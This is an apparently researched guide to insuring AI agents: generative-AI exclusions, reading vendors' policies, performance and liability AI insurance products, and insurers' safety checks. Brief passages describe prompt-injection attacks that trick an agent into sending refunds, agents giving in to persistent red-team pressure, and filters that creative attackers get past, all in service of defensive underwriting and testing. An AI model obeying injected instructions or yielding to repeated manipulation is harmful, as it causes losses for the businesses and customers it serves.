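Many US insurers build their policies from standard forms published by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Three ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. An insurer can add any of them to a policy as an endorsement, a document that changes the policy's terms.

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition the exclusions share. Generative AI is a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. A chatbot clearly fits this definition. A model that only predicts machine breakdowns probably doesn't, but an insurer could argue that its predictions are "responses".

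**CG 40 47** is the broadest of the three. It removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that arise out of generative AI. If a chatbot tells someone to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure them, the policy no longer pays. The policy still covers a visitor who slips in the vendor's office, and it should still cover injuries caused by AI that isn't generative.

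**CG 40 48** excludes cover only for personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The vendor loses cover if its chatbot defames someone but keeps it if the chatbot's advice leads to physical injury. A buyer worried mainly about physical harm could accept this exclusion.

**CG 35 08** applies to a separate form, products and completed operations insurance, which covers injury and damage from a company's finished products and work. It removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI. Injuries from the vendor's other products stay covered. The form doesn't cover personal and advertising injury, with or without CG 35 08.

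The words "arising out of" could make all three exclusions apply broadly. Suppose an engineer uses a chatbot to draft a maintenance manual, checks it badly, and a machine later injures a worker. The engineer's carelessness and the chatbot's error both contributed, and the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that no leading court case had yet addressed how to interpret the exclusions.

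The three exclusions matter little to the airline, because general liability insurance wouldn't cover its passengers' financial losses anyway. They matter far more to a hospital, a pharmacy or a factory. An airline that checks only for the well-known ISO forms could therefore miss the exclusions in tech E&O, which are the ones that would leave its losses uncovered.

### Broader exclusions and lower limits

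The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for D&O, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies. The exclusion's definition of AI, as quoted by Jones Day, includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That covers credit-scoring models as well as chatbots.

The exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged" use, development or deployment of AI by anyone. CSIS points out that an insurer could invoke it if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved. The exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to spot AI-generated content from someone else or has poor internal rules on AI. Hinton notes that an executive would have no cover against an investor lawsuit over exaggerating the company's AI or saying too little about it.

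If the airline's vendor had this exclusion in its tech E&O policy, the airline's claim would almost certainly fail. A vendor that sells only an AI agent would be paying for a policy that excludes nearly all of the vendor's business.

Some insurers keep AI losses in cyber and errors and omissions policies but cap what they pay for them with a sub-limit, a lower limit for one type of loss. CSIS describes these sub-limits as a small fraction of the policy's full limit. In the first section's example, the vendor owed the airline $1.5 million, and a $5 million policy paid all but the $100,000 retention. If the same policy had a $250,000 sub-limit for AI losses, the insurer would pay $250,000 and the vendor would have to pay the other $1.25 million, more than half of its $2 million in assets.

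Insurers can also reduce cover without adding an obvious exclusion. Fenwick warns that they may narrow a definition, revise the base form or restrict an exception to an existing exclusion. For example, an insurer could redefine "technology services" to mean only services performed by the vendor's staff. A buyer searching the policy for "artificial intelligence" would find nothing, even though the vendor had lost its cover for the agent.

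### Exclusions on file and exclusions in force

Many reports that insurers are abandoning AI rely on filings, in which insurers ask state regulators to let them use a new form. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI but doesn't change any policy. CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses. AIG filed for an exclusion but has said it has no current plans to use it.

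Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, counted more than 60 insurance groups that had filed for AI exclusions by November, and noted that some had not put them into effect. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage reviewed state filings and found 4,078 records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. Trades Coverage traced them to six ISO forms, so a buyer should check for more than the three described above.

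Even "in force" means only that the insurer can now use the form in that state. The records are also counted by state, so one insurer that filed one form nationwide could account for dozens of them. A buyer would most like to know how many policies have an exclusion attached, but nobody seems to have that number. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions, and a Verisk executive who helped write them told Insurance Journal that he didn't know either. In 2025 a co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, which sells replacement cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. RAND's finding that most insurers were still silent in September 2026 suggests that the prediction was far too high.

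Filings can also understate how common AI exclusions are. They mostly cover admitted insurers, whose policy forms are reviewed by state regulators. Surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks, are generally exempt from this review, and Independent Agent reports that some have added AI exclusions. An AI start-up might have to buy its cover from a surplus lines insurer.

McMullin expects insurers to adopt some form of AI exclusion quickly in most types of policy, but she also sees reasons for them to hold back, since a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. Past claims offer little guidance so far. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said in October 2026 that there had been very few. Most existing lawsuits concern other issues, so few of them will settle whether a vendor's policy covers a chatbot's bad advice. In one database that RAND examined, 60% of 249 generative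 AI cases concerned alleged intellectual property violations or improper training by developers.

### A study of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed public map of AI cover. They listed 55 threats, from false answers to deepfake fraud, and 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products expressly cover AI, six are older types such as cyber and tech E&O, and six are exclusions. Three people independently coded every pairing of threat and product from public evidence and settled their disagreements by discussion.

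A combination counted as affirmative if the insurer's public material named the threat or used a description broad enough to include it. It counted as silent if the product neither clearly covered nor excluded the threat, and as excluded if the wording removed the threat from coverage. For the rest, the insurer had no public position, often because the product had nothing to do with the threat.

| Code | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
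|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

Leung and colleagues treat their figure in the last column as an upper bound, and warn against concluding from it that insurers cover more than half of AI losses. They coded what insurers say in public, without seeing the policies that customers sign or the claims that insurers pay. A web page that promises cover for hallucinations was enough for an affirmative code.

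The choice of products also pushes the figure up. More than half of the 26 were included because they cover AI, and a niche policy with a handful of customers counts as much as standard tech E&O. The result is therefore compatible with Trout and colleagues' estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, since that estimate describes the risk insurers hold rather than the products on offer.

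The number of threats an exclusion removes depends heavily on how one reads its wording. Leung and colleagues coded Berkley's absolute exclusion as removing 39 of the 55 threats and the ISO exclusions as removing only three. For the ISO exclusions, they counted only the threats that the published wording directly captures, and they expect the real reach to be wider.

In a companion paper, Leung and three colleagues compared the map with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products expressly covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the recorded incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift surely occurs but rarely makes the news. Even so, a buyer shouldn't judge how common a risk is by whether insurers advertise cover for it.

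The most useful finding for the airline is about false answers. Insurers claimed that eight AI insurance products covered them, but whether technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) insurance would pay depended on the policy's wording, so the airline has to read its vendor's policy.

### Reading the vendor's policy

Most buyers ask for a certificate of insurance, a short summary that the vendor's broker usually prepares. It lists the insurers, types of policy, dates and limits. It rarely mentions exclusions, and the standard US form has a notice saying it is for information only and doesn't change the policy. A certificate for $5 million of tech E&O could look the same whether the policy covers the agent in full, pays at most $250,000 for AI losses or excludes AI completely.

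The buyer should ask for the vendor's complete policies, with the premiums blacked out if the vendor prefers. For an agent that talks to the public, the buyer needs at least the tech E&O, general liability and cyber policies. Each policy's schedule of forms lists every endorsement by number, so it is the quickest place to start. The buyer should look for CG 40 47, CG 40 48, CG 35 08 and Berkley's PC 51380, then ask for a copy of any other endorsement whose title mentions AI, algorithms, automated decisions or professional services. Insurers write their own AI exclusions, so a policy without these four forms may still contain one.

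The next things to check are the policy's definitions, especially those of the insured services and of a "wrongful act", the kind of mistake that triggers cover. If the policy describes the vendor as a web design company, the airline may have trouble claiming for an AI agent. The vendor's application for the policy also matters, because an insurer may contest a claim if the vendor said that it didn't use AI, or described a product that only drafts replies for staff when it actually sends them to passengers.

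The buyer should then describe a specific loss to the vendor's broker and ask for written answers:

- If the agent gives thousands of passengers a false answer and the airline has to compensate them, which policy pays, and under which clause?
- Does any exclusion or sub-limit apply because AI was involved, or because someone alleges that it was?
- Does the answer change if the fault began in another company's model?
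- Does the insurer know that the agent answers the public without human review?
- Has the insurer filed an AI exclusion, and does it plan to add one at the next renewal?

"Does this policy cover AI?" is too broad a question, because a broker can truthfully answer yes if the policy covers only one type of AI loss. The broker also works for the vendor, and its opinion doesn't normally bind the insurer. If the contract is large, the buyer should ask for an endorsement in which the insurer confirms that the policy covers the vendor's AI agent. Asking is risky for the vendor, because an insurer that hadn't thought about the agent may exclude it at renewal. But the buyer is better off learning this before it depends on the product.

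If the policy has an AI exclusion, the vendor can try to narrow it. Jones Day suggests replacing vague phrases such as "arising out of", defining AI more tightly, and adding exceptions for incidental use, negligence or bodily injury. An exception for incidental use helps a law firm whose staff sometimes use a chatbot, but it doesn't help a vendor that sells one. The vendor needs the exclusion removed or an exception that names its product.

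### One false answer and two kinds of loss

Suppose the vendor also sells its agent to a pharmacy chain. The agent wrongly tells a customer that she can safely take two medicines together. She ends up in hospital and sues the vendor for $800,000. This is the same kind of error as stating a false refund rule, but it leads to a different claim.

| Vendor's policy | Airline passengers lose money | Pharmacy customer is injured |
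|---|---|---|
| General liability with no AI exclusion | No | Possibly, unless it excludes professional advice |
| General liability with CG 40 47 | No | No |
| General liability with CG 40 48 only | No | Possibly, as if there were no AI exclusion |
| Tech E&O that doesn't mention AI | Probably | Often not, because many policies exclude bodily injury |
| Tech E&O with Berkley's exclusion | No | No |
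| Cyber | No, unless a security failure caused the error | No, unless a security failure caused the error |
| Media, or directors and officers | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

The airline should focus on tech E&O. A single mistake may cost too little for the policy to pay out. Air Canada's chatbot cost the company only C$812, according to CSIS, and a normal retention is far higher. Insurance becomes useful when the agent repeats a mistake to thousands of people, so the airline should also check how the policy counts related claims. If the policy treats each passenger's claim as a separate loss with its own $100,000 retention, the insurer might never pay anything, but if it combines them into one claim, the vendor pays the retention only once.

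The pharmacy is in a worse position, although its vendor may hold both $5 million of tech E&O and a general liability policy. Many tech E&O insurers exclude bodily injury because they expect general liability to cover it. If the general liability insurer adds CG 40 47, neither policy pays for the injured customer, and the vendor's certificate doesn't show this. The pharmacy could ask the vendor to have CG 40 47 removed or to add bodily injury cover to its tech E&O. If neither insurer agrees, the vendor will have to find a policy written for AI, or the pharmacy can have the agent pass every question about medicines to a pharmacist.

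## Choosing insurance written for AI

A vendor whose ordinary policies exclude AI losses, or don't clearly cover them, can buy affirmative AI cover, which expressly names AI failures. Most of these products are either performance insurance or liability insurance, and one kind usually won't pay for losses the other covers.

### How performance insurance works

A performance policy normally starts from a guarantee in the vendor's contract with the buyer. The vendor and buyer agree on a task, a metric, a set of test cases, a measuring period and a payment formula. The insurer covers what the vendor owes under the guarantee. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic gives examples such as a guarantee that a quality-control system will detect 95% of defects.

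Suppose the airline's vendor guarantees that its agent will answer 95% of questions correctly, and owes $50,000 for each percentage point below that. Each quarter, the two companies draw 1,000 conversations at random, and reviewers check them against the published fare rules. One quarter, the reviewers find 910 correct answers, or 91%, which is four points short. The airline receives $200,000, and the insurer pays all of it except any retention.

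If the measured score is below the guaranteed score, the vendor owes a set amount for each point of the shortfall. The insurer pays the total, less any retention, up to the policy limit. If the measured score is at or above the guaranteed score, neither the vendor nor the insurer owes anything.

If the agent's true accuracy were exactly 95%, a sample of 1,000 would show accuracy below 95% in nearly half of all quarters by chance. Under this formula, the vendor would owe an average of about $14,000 a quarter for an agent working as promised. A sample of 10,000 would cut that average to about $4,000.

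Insurers therefore want the guarantee to be lower than the accuracy they expect. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a set of slides by an underwriter at the reinsurer Munich Re, describes the insured risk as more errors than expected. According to Emerj, Munich Re estimates how much a metric is likely to vary before setting the threshold. An agent with a 95% guarantee might normally score 97%, so the airline should ask for the expected score as well as the guaranteed one.

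Generative AI is harder to score than a fraud detector because a question can have many acceptable answers. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* recommends tying the test to a single task, restricting the topics users can ask about, and defining in advance what counts as a hallucination. The test cases should cover the whole range of permitted questions or a representative sample. For example, if the guarantee covers only answers about fare rules, it won't cover a false answer about visas, even one that causes serious trouble.

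The payout formula also has to match the buyer's losses. At 20,000 conversations a day, a four-point shortfall in accuracy means 72,000 extra wrong answers in a 90-day quarter. The $200,000 payout comes to less than $3 per wrong answer. If each one costs the airline $6 in staff time to correct, the airline loses $432,000 and recovers less than half of it.

With a preset payment, nobody needs to prove the size of the loss. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, reports that some insurers are experimenting with such payments for AI failures. Munich Re's product can instead cover the buyer's actual losses when, for example, a fraud detector misses its guaranteed 99% detection rate. This matches the payment more closely to the loss, but gives the parties more to dispute.

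### Terms that can stop a performance payment

One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) gives sample terms that are unusually specific for this market. They cover a warranty from Armilla, which tests the vendor's model and then guarantees the buyer that the model will meet the performance and fairness scores in the test report. The premium is 3% to 5% of the model's subscription price, and there is no deductible. The assessment costs $10,000 to $20,000, and customers of the same model can share one.

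The warranty pays at most the annual cost of the model, so it amounts to a refund guarantee. On a $100,000 contract, the premium would be $3,000 to $5,000, and the airline could recover no more than $100,000, half of what the vendor owed in the example above. The airline must notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem before making a claim.

The warranty excludes several likely causes of failure, including downtime, cyberattacks, deliberate attempts to fool the model, and uses outside the tested purpose. It also excludes changes by the vendor that alter the model's performance. Vendors update AI agents often, so this exclusion could apply to the event the airline fears most, an update that makes the agent worse.

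A change by the frontier developer creates a similar problem. According to Munich Re's paper, if the underlying model's performance falls, the insurer can pause the policy or adjust the guaranteed score or the price. The insurer can also pause the policy if it only expects a significant decline, so the airline could lose its protection when it needs it. The airline's contract should require the vendor to report a pause immediately and, until cover resumes, either go back to an earlier version of the model or restrict the agent.

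### How AI liability insurance works

An AI liability policy pays claims like the liability policy in the first section, but its wording lists the AI failures it covers. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives the example of a retailer whose chatbot quotes a refund policy the retailer doesn't offer. Customers bring a class action, and the retailer's insurance pays the settlement and agreed defence costs.

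Armilla lists six types of cover:

- financial loss from model errors and hallucinations
- harmful outputs, such as defamation or the disclosure of trade secrets
- mistakes by AI agents, such as failing to pass a decision to a person
- privacy failures without a security breach
- damage to other people's property
- regulatory investigations and fines

This is much clearer than a tech E&O policy that never mentions AI, but the buyer still has to find out what triggers payment. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* ties nearly every item to an AI system's "underperformance". In one example, the policy lists an accuracy metric for a procurement agent, and the insurer responds to claims after the agent falls below it. If every claim had to meet that test, an agent that stayed above its target but invented one disastrous refund rule might not be covered. Armilla's retailer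 example mentions no metric, so the trigger may vary between policies, and the airline should ask for it in writing.

Insurers may also disagree over who should cover a loss with several causes. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a message that cause a vendor's AI agent to send refunds it shouldn't. The vendor's cyber insurer could attribute the loss to the AI, while its AI insurer attributes it to the attack. In February 2026 Chaucer, a Lloyd's insurer, and Armilla launched a joint arrangement called Vanguard AI to reduce such disputes. Armilla's policy applies to AI failures where no cyber event has occurred, Chaucer's covers cyber losses and technology services, and agreed rules divide mixed losses between them. A vendor that buys from two unconnected insurers won't have those rules. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* suggests asking the broker about the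 policy's method for determining whether AI caused a loss.

### The main products

**Munich Re's aiSure** has existed since 2018 and is mainly performance insurance. One version funds a vendor's guarantee to its customers, another covers a company's own losses from AI it built or bought, and a third covers discrimination lawsuits. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists a policy for copyright claims over AI outputs. In 2026 Mosaic began selling aiSure cover of up to €15 million for vendors' guarantees. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* notes that outages, data breaches and negligent deployment still fall under cyber and tech E&O insurance.

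Mosaic needs past data comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, so it can judge whether the promised accuracy is realistic. A start-up with a new agent won't have this data, but the airline could collect it during a pilot, with staff checking the agent's answers before passengers see them.

**Armilla's liability policy** went on sale in April 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it was available to US companies for claims anywhere in the world. Armilla raised the limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026 (Armilla, 2026). The insurers Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex now back the policy.

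Armilla's product page also gives a limit of $5 million per model. A vendor that sells one agent may therefore have only $5 million of cover available, although its certificate shows $25 million. The buyer should ask whether "model" means the vendor's whole product or the frontier developer's model inside it, since several of the vendor's products might use the same frontier model.

The January announcement describes the policy as "all risks", which normally means it covers everything it doesn't exclude. But the product page names particular failures, lists no exclusions, and says that cover depends on the wording issued. The announcement also says the policy now includes traditional general liability cover, which would normally pay for bodily injury. The six items on the product page include property damage but not bodily injury. The pharmacy in the previous section would need to see the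 policy itself to know what it covers.

**The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC)** arranged a policy in February 2026 for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. ElevenLabs first had to pass AIUC's certification audit, AIUC-1. Its announcement omits the policy's limit, price, exclusions and insurer. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, a 2026 analysis by an insurance consultant, identifies the insurer as Beazley.

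Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* gives the only public limit for AIUC's policies, reporting in July 2025 that they covered losses of up to $50 million. ElevenLabs may have bought a different limit. According to VentureBeat, AIUC covers failures such as data breaches, discriminatory hiring, copyright infringement and wrong automated decisions. Reinsurance News reports that AIUC offers cover to vendors and their customers.

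ElevenLabs' policy may not cover a company that builds its own agent on ElevenLabs' platform. ElevenLabs tells these customers that their agents are up to 75% of the way to certification, so they have to complete the rest themselves. If the airline's vendor uses the platform, the airline should ask for insurance in the vendor's name.

**Testudo** covers third-party claims over the outputs of generative AI, including legal costs. Atrium, one of its backers, announced a limit of $9.25 million per policyholder, with Apollo and QBE as the other insurers. Atrium's announcement describes the customers as enterprises that deploy generative AI, so the product may suit the airline better than its vendor. Ross (2026), writing for S&P Global Market Intelligence, quotes Testudo's chief executive as saying that the company can offer a price within an hour. The price depends on the customer's business,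 how it uses AI and which company supplies the underlying model, but an hour leaves little time to examine how the customer's own system behaves.

**Harbor** launched in October 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). Its software lists a company's agents, blocks actions that break the company's rules, and reassesses each agent whenever its model, tools or data change. Harbor then insures the remaining risk. The software could reduce harm directly, for example by stopping a bad refund before the agent sends it. But Harbor's launch announcement doesn't name an insurer or state a coverage limit. The $10 million is investment in the company, not money available to pay claims.

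Rosanes (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* that the cyber insurer Cowbell launched another new policy in November 2026, for small firms' losses outside standard cyber and general liability policies.

| Product | When it pays | Published limit | Insurers | Published exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure through Mosaic | A model misses its guaranteed score | €15 million | Mosaic with Munich Re | Outages, data breaches, negligent deployment |
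| Armilla warranty (2024 sample) | A model misses its tested scores | One year's cost of the model | Not named in the sample | Downtime, attacks, untested uses, vendor's changes |
| Armilla liability | Others claim for listed AI failures | $25 million per company, $5 million per model | Chaucer, AXIS Capital, Convex | None on the product page |
| AIUC for ElevenLabs | A voice agent causes a loss | None; AIUC advertises up to $50 million | Reportedly Beazley | None |
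| Testudo | Others claim over generative AI outputs | $9.25 million | Apollo, Atrium, QBE | None in the backer's announcement |
| Harbor | An agent fails or causes a loss | None | None named | None |

Apart from the sample warranty, the table relies on announcements, interviews and sales pages. "None" in the last column means the public material lists no exclusions, but the policies will certainly have some. The buyer has to read the policy before accepting any of these products.

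Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, which design and sell policies on behalf of insurers. Leung and colleagues find that such firms dominate the market for affirmative AI cover. The insurer behind the policy pays the claims, so the buyer should check the insurer's name and financial rating, and ask when its agreement with the agent ends. If the insurer withdraws, the vendor may be unable to renew and could have no cover for claims made later.

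### AI endorsements on ordinary policies

A small vendor may find it easier to add an AI endorsement to its existing tech E&O policy. Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox offer such endorsements, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that the insurer CFC is also adding AI wording to tech E&O.

This avoids a gap between two policies, and the airline may need nothing more if the endorsement clearly covers false answers. The Geneva Association warns that such extensions typically come with sub-limits or conditions. They also do little for safety. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that insurers price them without examining the AI, using revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims, as they would for payroll software.

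The products differ widely in the breadth of coverage they advertise. Of the 55 threats in Leung and colleagues' map, AIUC's public material covers 44, an AI endorsement to the insurer Coalition's cyber policy covers 41, Armilla's liability policy 30, Testudo's 22 and aiSure 12. These counts are a poor basis for ranking the products. AiSure's is low because it insures a specific guarantee, which may be worth more to the buyer of a fraud detector than a broad promise about AI failures.

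### Premiums, sales and claims

Munich Re, Armilla, AIUC and Testudo have published no totals for policies sold, premiums collected or claims paid. Armilla advertises more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, but these are not insurance policies. Bertram says that the type of cover Mosaic sells has a claims history going back to 2018, but gives no figures.

The market is probably still very small. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reported that aiSure found few buyers at first, though business later picked up. Insurance Thought Leadership describes total premiums for dedicated AI liability cover in 2026 as "immaterial" and claims as sparse. This fits AIUC's estimate that ordinary policies hold most of insurers' exposure to AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry dismiss AIUC's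 warnings about that exposure as part of a campaign to sell new products.

Prices are almost as obscure. Armilla's 2024 warranty has a rare published rate, 3% to 5%, but it's for a refund guarantee. Munich Re bases its premium on the model's quality and stability, and Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's price reflects how safe the system is. Neither company publishes a rate that the airline could use to estimate how much a safer agent would save its vendor.

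Insurers also disagree about whether they can price this risk at all. In *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025), Armilla's chief executive says that the company doesn't need years of claims data because it can estimate how likely a model is to fail. Insurance Thought Leadership replies that an insurer also needs to know how often failures lead to claims, how much those claims cost and how many could arrive together. Nobody has publicly shown how to get those numbers from a test score. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also thinks that unreliable evaluations and restricted access to some frontier models are making accurate pricing harder, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026).

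The sceptics have the stronger argument about liability insurance. A performance insurer can largely avoid the problem because the contract sets a dollar amount for each missing point. A liability insurer has to predict what courts will award. If it guesses too low, it may raise its prices sharply or leave the market after a few large claims, and the vendor could then be unable to maintain the insurance it promised. A buyer that depends on the agent should have the vendor start renewal talks several months early.

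### Limits against known losses

The available limits are large enough for many individual disputes. Munich Re cites a $365,000 settlement in 2023 between the US employment regulator and a tutoring company over AI in hiring. Every limit in the table exceeds that amount, except perhaps the warranty's. To pay out, the policy would also have to cover discrimination and settlements with a regulator.

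The largest known losses are a poor guide to the coverage limit a vendor needs, because they involved different risks. Ross describes a Hong Kong employee who sent about $25 million to a fraudster after a deepfake video call. The employer was the victim, so it would claim on crime insurance rather than liability insurance. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was 60 times Armilla's maximum limit, but it concerned pirated books used for training, which an airline's chatbot vendor is unlikely to have copied.

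Ross also mentions lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives. These lawsuits are closer to the risk posed by an agent that talks to the public, and they show why a healthcare buyer can't ignore bodily injury cover.

The airline's main risk is that the same mistake affects many of the vendor's customers and uses up the limit. The faulty update in the earlier example cost the airline $60,000 a day, so its losses alone would take about 83 days to reach $5 million. If 50 customers each lost that much, their combined losses would reach $5 million in under two days and $25 million in under nine. Trout and colleagues think AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry cooperates on data, standards and pricing. Until then, a daily check of the agent's answers may protect the airline better than a higher limit.

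### Matching the insurance to the purchase

The two designs pay out very differently when the same agent fails. The table below uses the 95% guarantee from this section and assumes a liability policy with a $100,000 retention and no metric that the agent must miss before the insurer pays.

| What happens | Performance insurance | Liability insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to 91%, and the airline hires extra staff | Pays $200,000 | Usually pays nothing |
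| Accuracy is 96%, but 10,000 passengers lose $150 each through a false refund rule | Pays nothing | Pays $1.4 million of the $1.5 million |
| An attacker tricks the agent into sending refunds | Often excluded | Depends on how it treats cyber events |
| The agent is offline for a week | Usually excluded | Usually a matter for tech E&O or cyber |
| The frontier developer's update makes the agent worse | The insurer may pause or change the policy | Depends on the exclusions |

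Performance insurance suits a product that makes many similar decisions that someone can later check, such as one that detects fraud, inspects parts or values houses. Munich Re recommends aiSure for frequent, small losses. The buyer is still exposed to a rare, expensive error that barely changes average performance, and to claims by outsiders unless the guarantee covers them.

Liability insurance is the usual first choice for an AI agent that deals with the public. But the airline still bears its own extra costs and lost sales unless the vendor is legally responsible for them and the policy covers them. The airline can cheaply reduce this exposure by negotiating a service credit, which is a discount on the vendor's fees when the agent's accuracy falls, even if nobody insures the credit.

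Rejected applicants may sue an employer that used a hiring tool, as well as the tool's vendor, so the employer should have its own discrimination cover. Munich Re's paper points out that a model can pass an agreed fairness test and still lose a discrimination case, because researchers' definitions of fairness differ from the law's. Insurance that pays only after a failed fairness test could leave the employer uncovered in that case.

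A buyer can also take out performance insurance itself. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* offers this for AI that a company has bought or built. In its example, a bank uses AI to value homes and recovers its losses when the model makes a mistake that a human valuer wouldn't have made. With this insurance, the airline's compensation wouldn't depend on the vendor's solvency or the liability cap in their contract. But the airline would pay the premium, so the vendor would have less incentive to improve its agent. The airline could restore some of that incentive by making the vendor reimburse any part of the premium above an agreed amount.

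## Judging the safety conditions that insurers attach

Insurance makes an AI agent safer only if the insurer finds out how the agent behaves and gives the vendor a strong reason to fix any problems. Insurers have several tools for this, many borrowed from cyber insurance. Some can show how the agent behaves, but others mainly show how well the vendor keeps records.

### Refusals and questionnaires

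Refusing cover is an insurer's strongest threat, but it has no force if another insurer will cover the vendor without asking questions. Trout and colleagues warn that underwriters lose the power to insist on good practice when insurers compete hard for customers, and they want reinsurers to hold insurers to minimum requirements. The value of a refusal also depends on the quality of the information the insurer bases it on.

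A questionnaire is the easiest way for an insurer to gather information. Trout and colleagues would ask whether the agent deals with customers, whether it takes actions or only recommends them, and how much people supervise it. They expect some of the most useful answers to concern the vendor's staff: who manages AI risk, what powers they have, and whether they can explain basic safeguards such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should be able to do at most two of three risky things: read untrusted input, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. An agent that reads passengers' messages, looks up their bookings and issues refunds does all three, and a competent underwriter could see this from honest answers without testing the agent.

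But a form can't show how often the agent invents a refund policy. Policyholders often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and correct answers can become outdated within months. Insurers may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurers may have chosen better-run customers than average, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

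### Audits and tests

An outside auditor checks the vendor's evidence and can find that the agent has access to more records than it needs, that nobody has planned how to switch it off, or that the vendor can't restore an earlier version after a bad update. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing, with time in between for the vendor to fix problems with the insurer's help.

Documents can show that a safeguard exists without showing that it works. Trout and colleagues compare relying on them to asking whether a car has brakes instead of measuring its stopping distance. Auditors are also likely to vary in quality. By some estimates, more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the UK, and few if any hold certification from the national accreditation service.

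Tests come closer to the agent's real behaviour. Trout and colleagues describe four kinds, each of which would find different faults in the airline's agent:

- A benchmark puts the same questions to many systems. It allows comparisons but says very little about the airline's own fare rules.
- A performance evaluation gives the agent realistic tasks and counts its mistakes, such as wrong answers about refunds.
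- In red teaming, testers attack the agent, for example by trying to trick it into sending a refund. They should keep trying over a long conversation, because an agent that refuses the first request may give in by the tenth.
- In chaos testing, testers break part of the system on purpose. They might feed the agent a corrupted fare table to see whether it notices or passes the errors on to passengers.

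Such tests can distinguish careful companies from careless ones. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models, the results varied widely, although the models were about equally capable. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the difference to safeguards.

Rare failures are much harder to find. If testers put 5,000 randomly chosen passenger questions to the agent and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.06%, at a 95% confidence level. At 20,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean 12 serious errors a day. If the testers chose the questions as attacks, the result wouldn't support this estimate, because attacks aren't a random sample of what passengers ask.

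The results also depend on how much access the vendor gives the testers. A tester who can use only the public chat window may never discover that the agent can change bookings. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to charge meaningfully less when a vendor allows deeper access.

### Prices and retentions

A price difference turns what the insurer has learned by other means into a cost or saving for the vendor. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports. Reinsurance News quotes AIUC as saying that both the price and the availability of its cover depend on audit results.

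A well-set premium would be lower for strong safeguards than for weak ones. For example, the CaMeL design keeps an agent's instructions separate from the data it reads, which guarantees protection against some commands hidden in that data. An ordinary filter screens for such commands, but a creative attacker can get past it. If an insurer gives the same discount for either as "prompt injection defences", vendors have an incentive to choose the cheaper filter.

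A retention gives a solvent vendor a reason to be careful even when the insurer knows nothing about the agent. But a large retention can hide problems from the insurer. Suppose the agent makes one $400 mistake every day. The losses total $146,000 a year, but if each counts separately and falls below the retention, the vendor never makes a claim. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani says that companies often write off small AI losses and insurers may never see them. The podcast's host invested in AIUC. The insurer could require the vendor to report incidents below the retention too.

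### Monitoring and investigation

Within a year, the vendor may switch the agent to a new model, connect it to the refund system or expand it from a small pilot to every passenger. An insurer that checks only at renewal would miss these changes.

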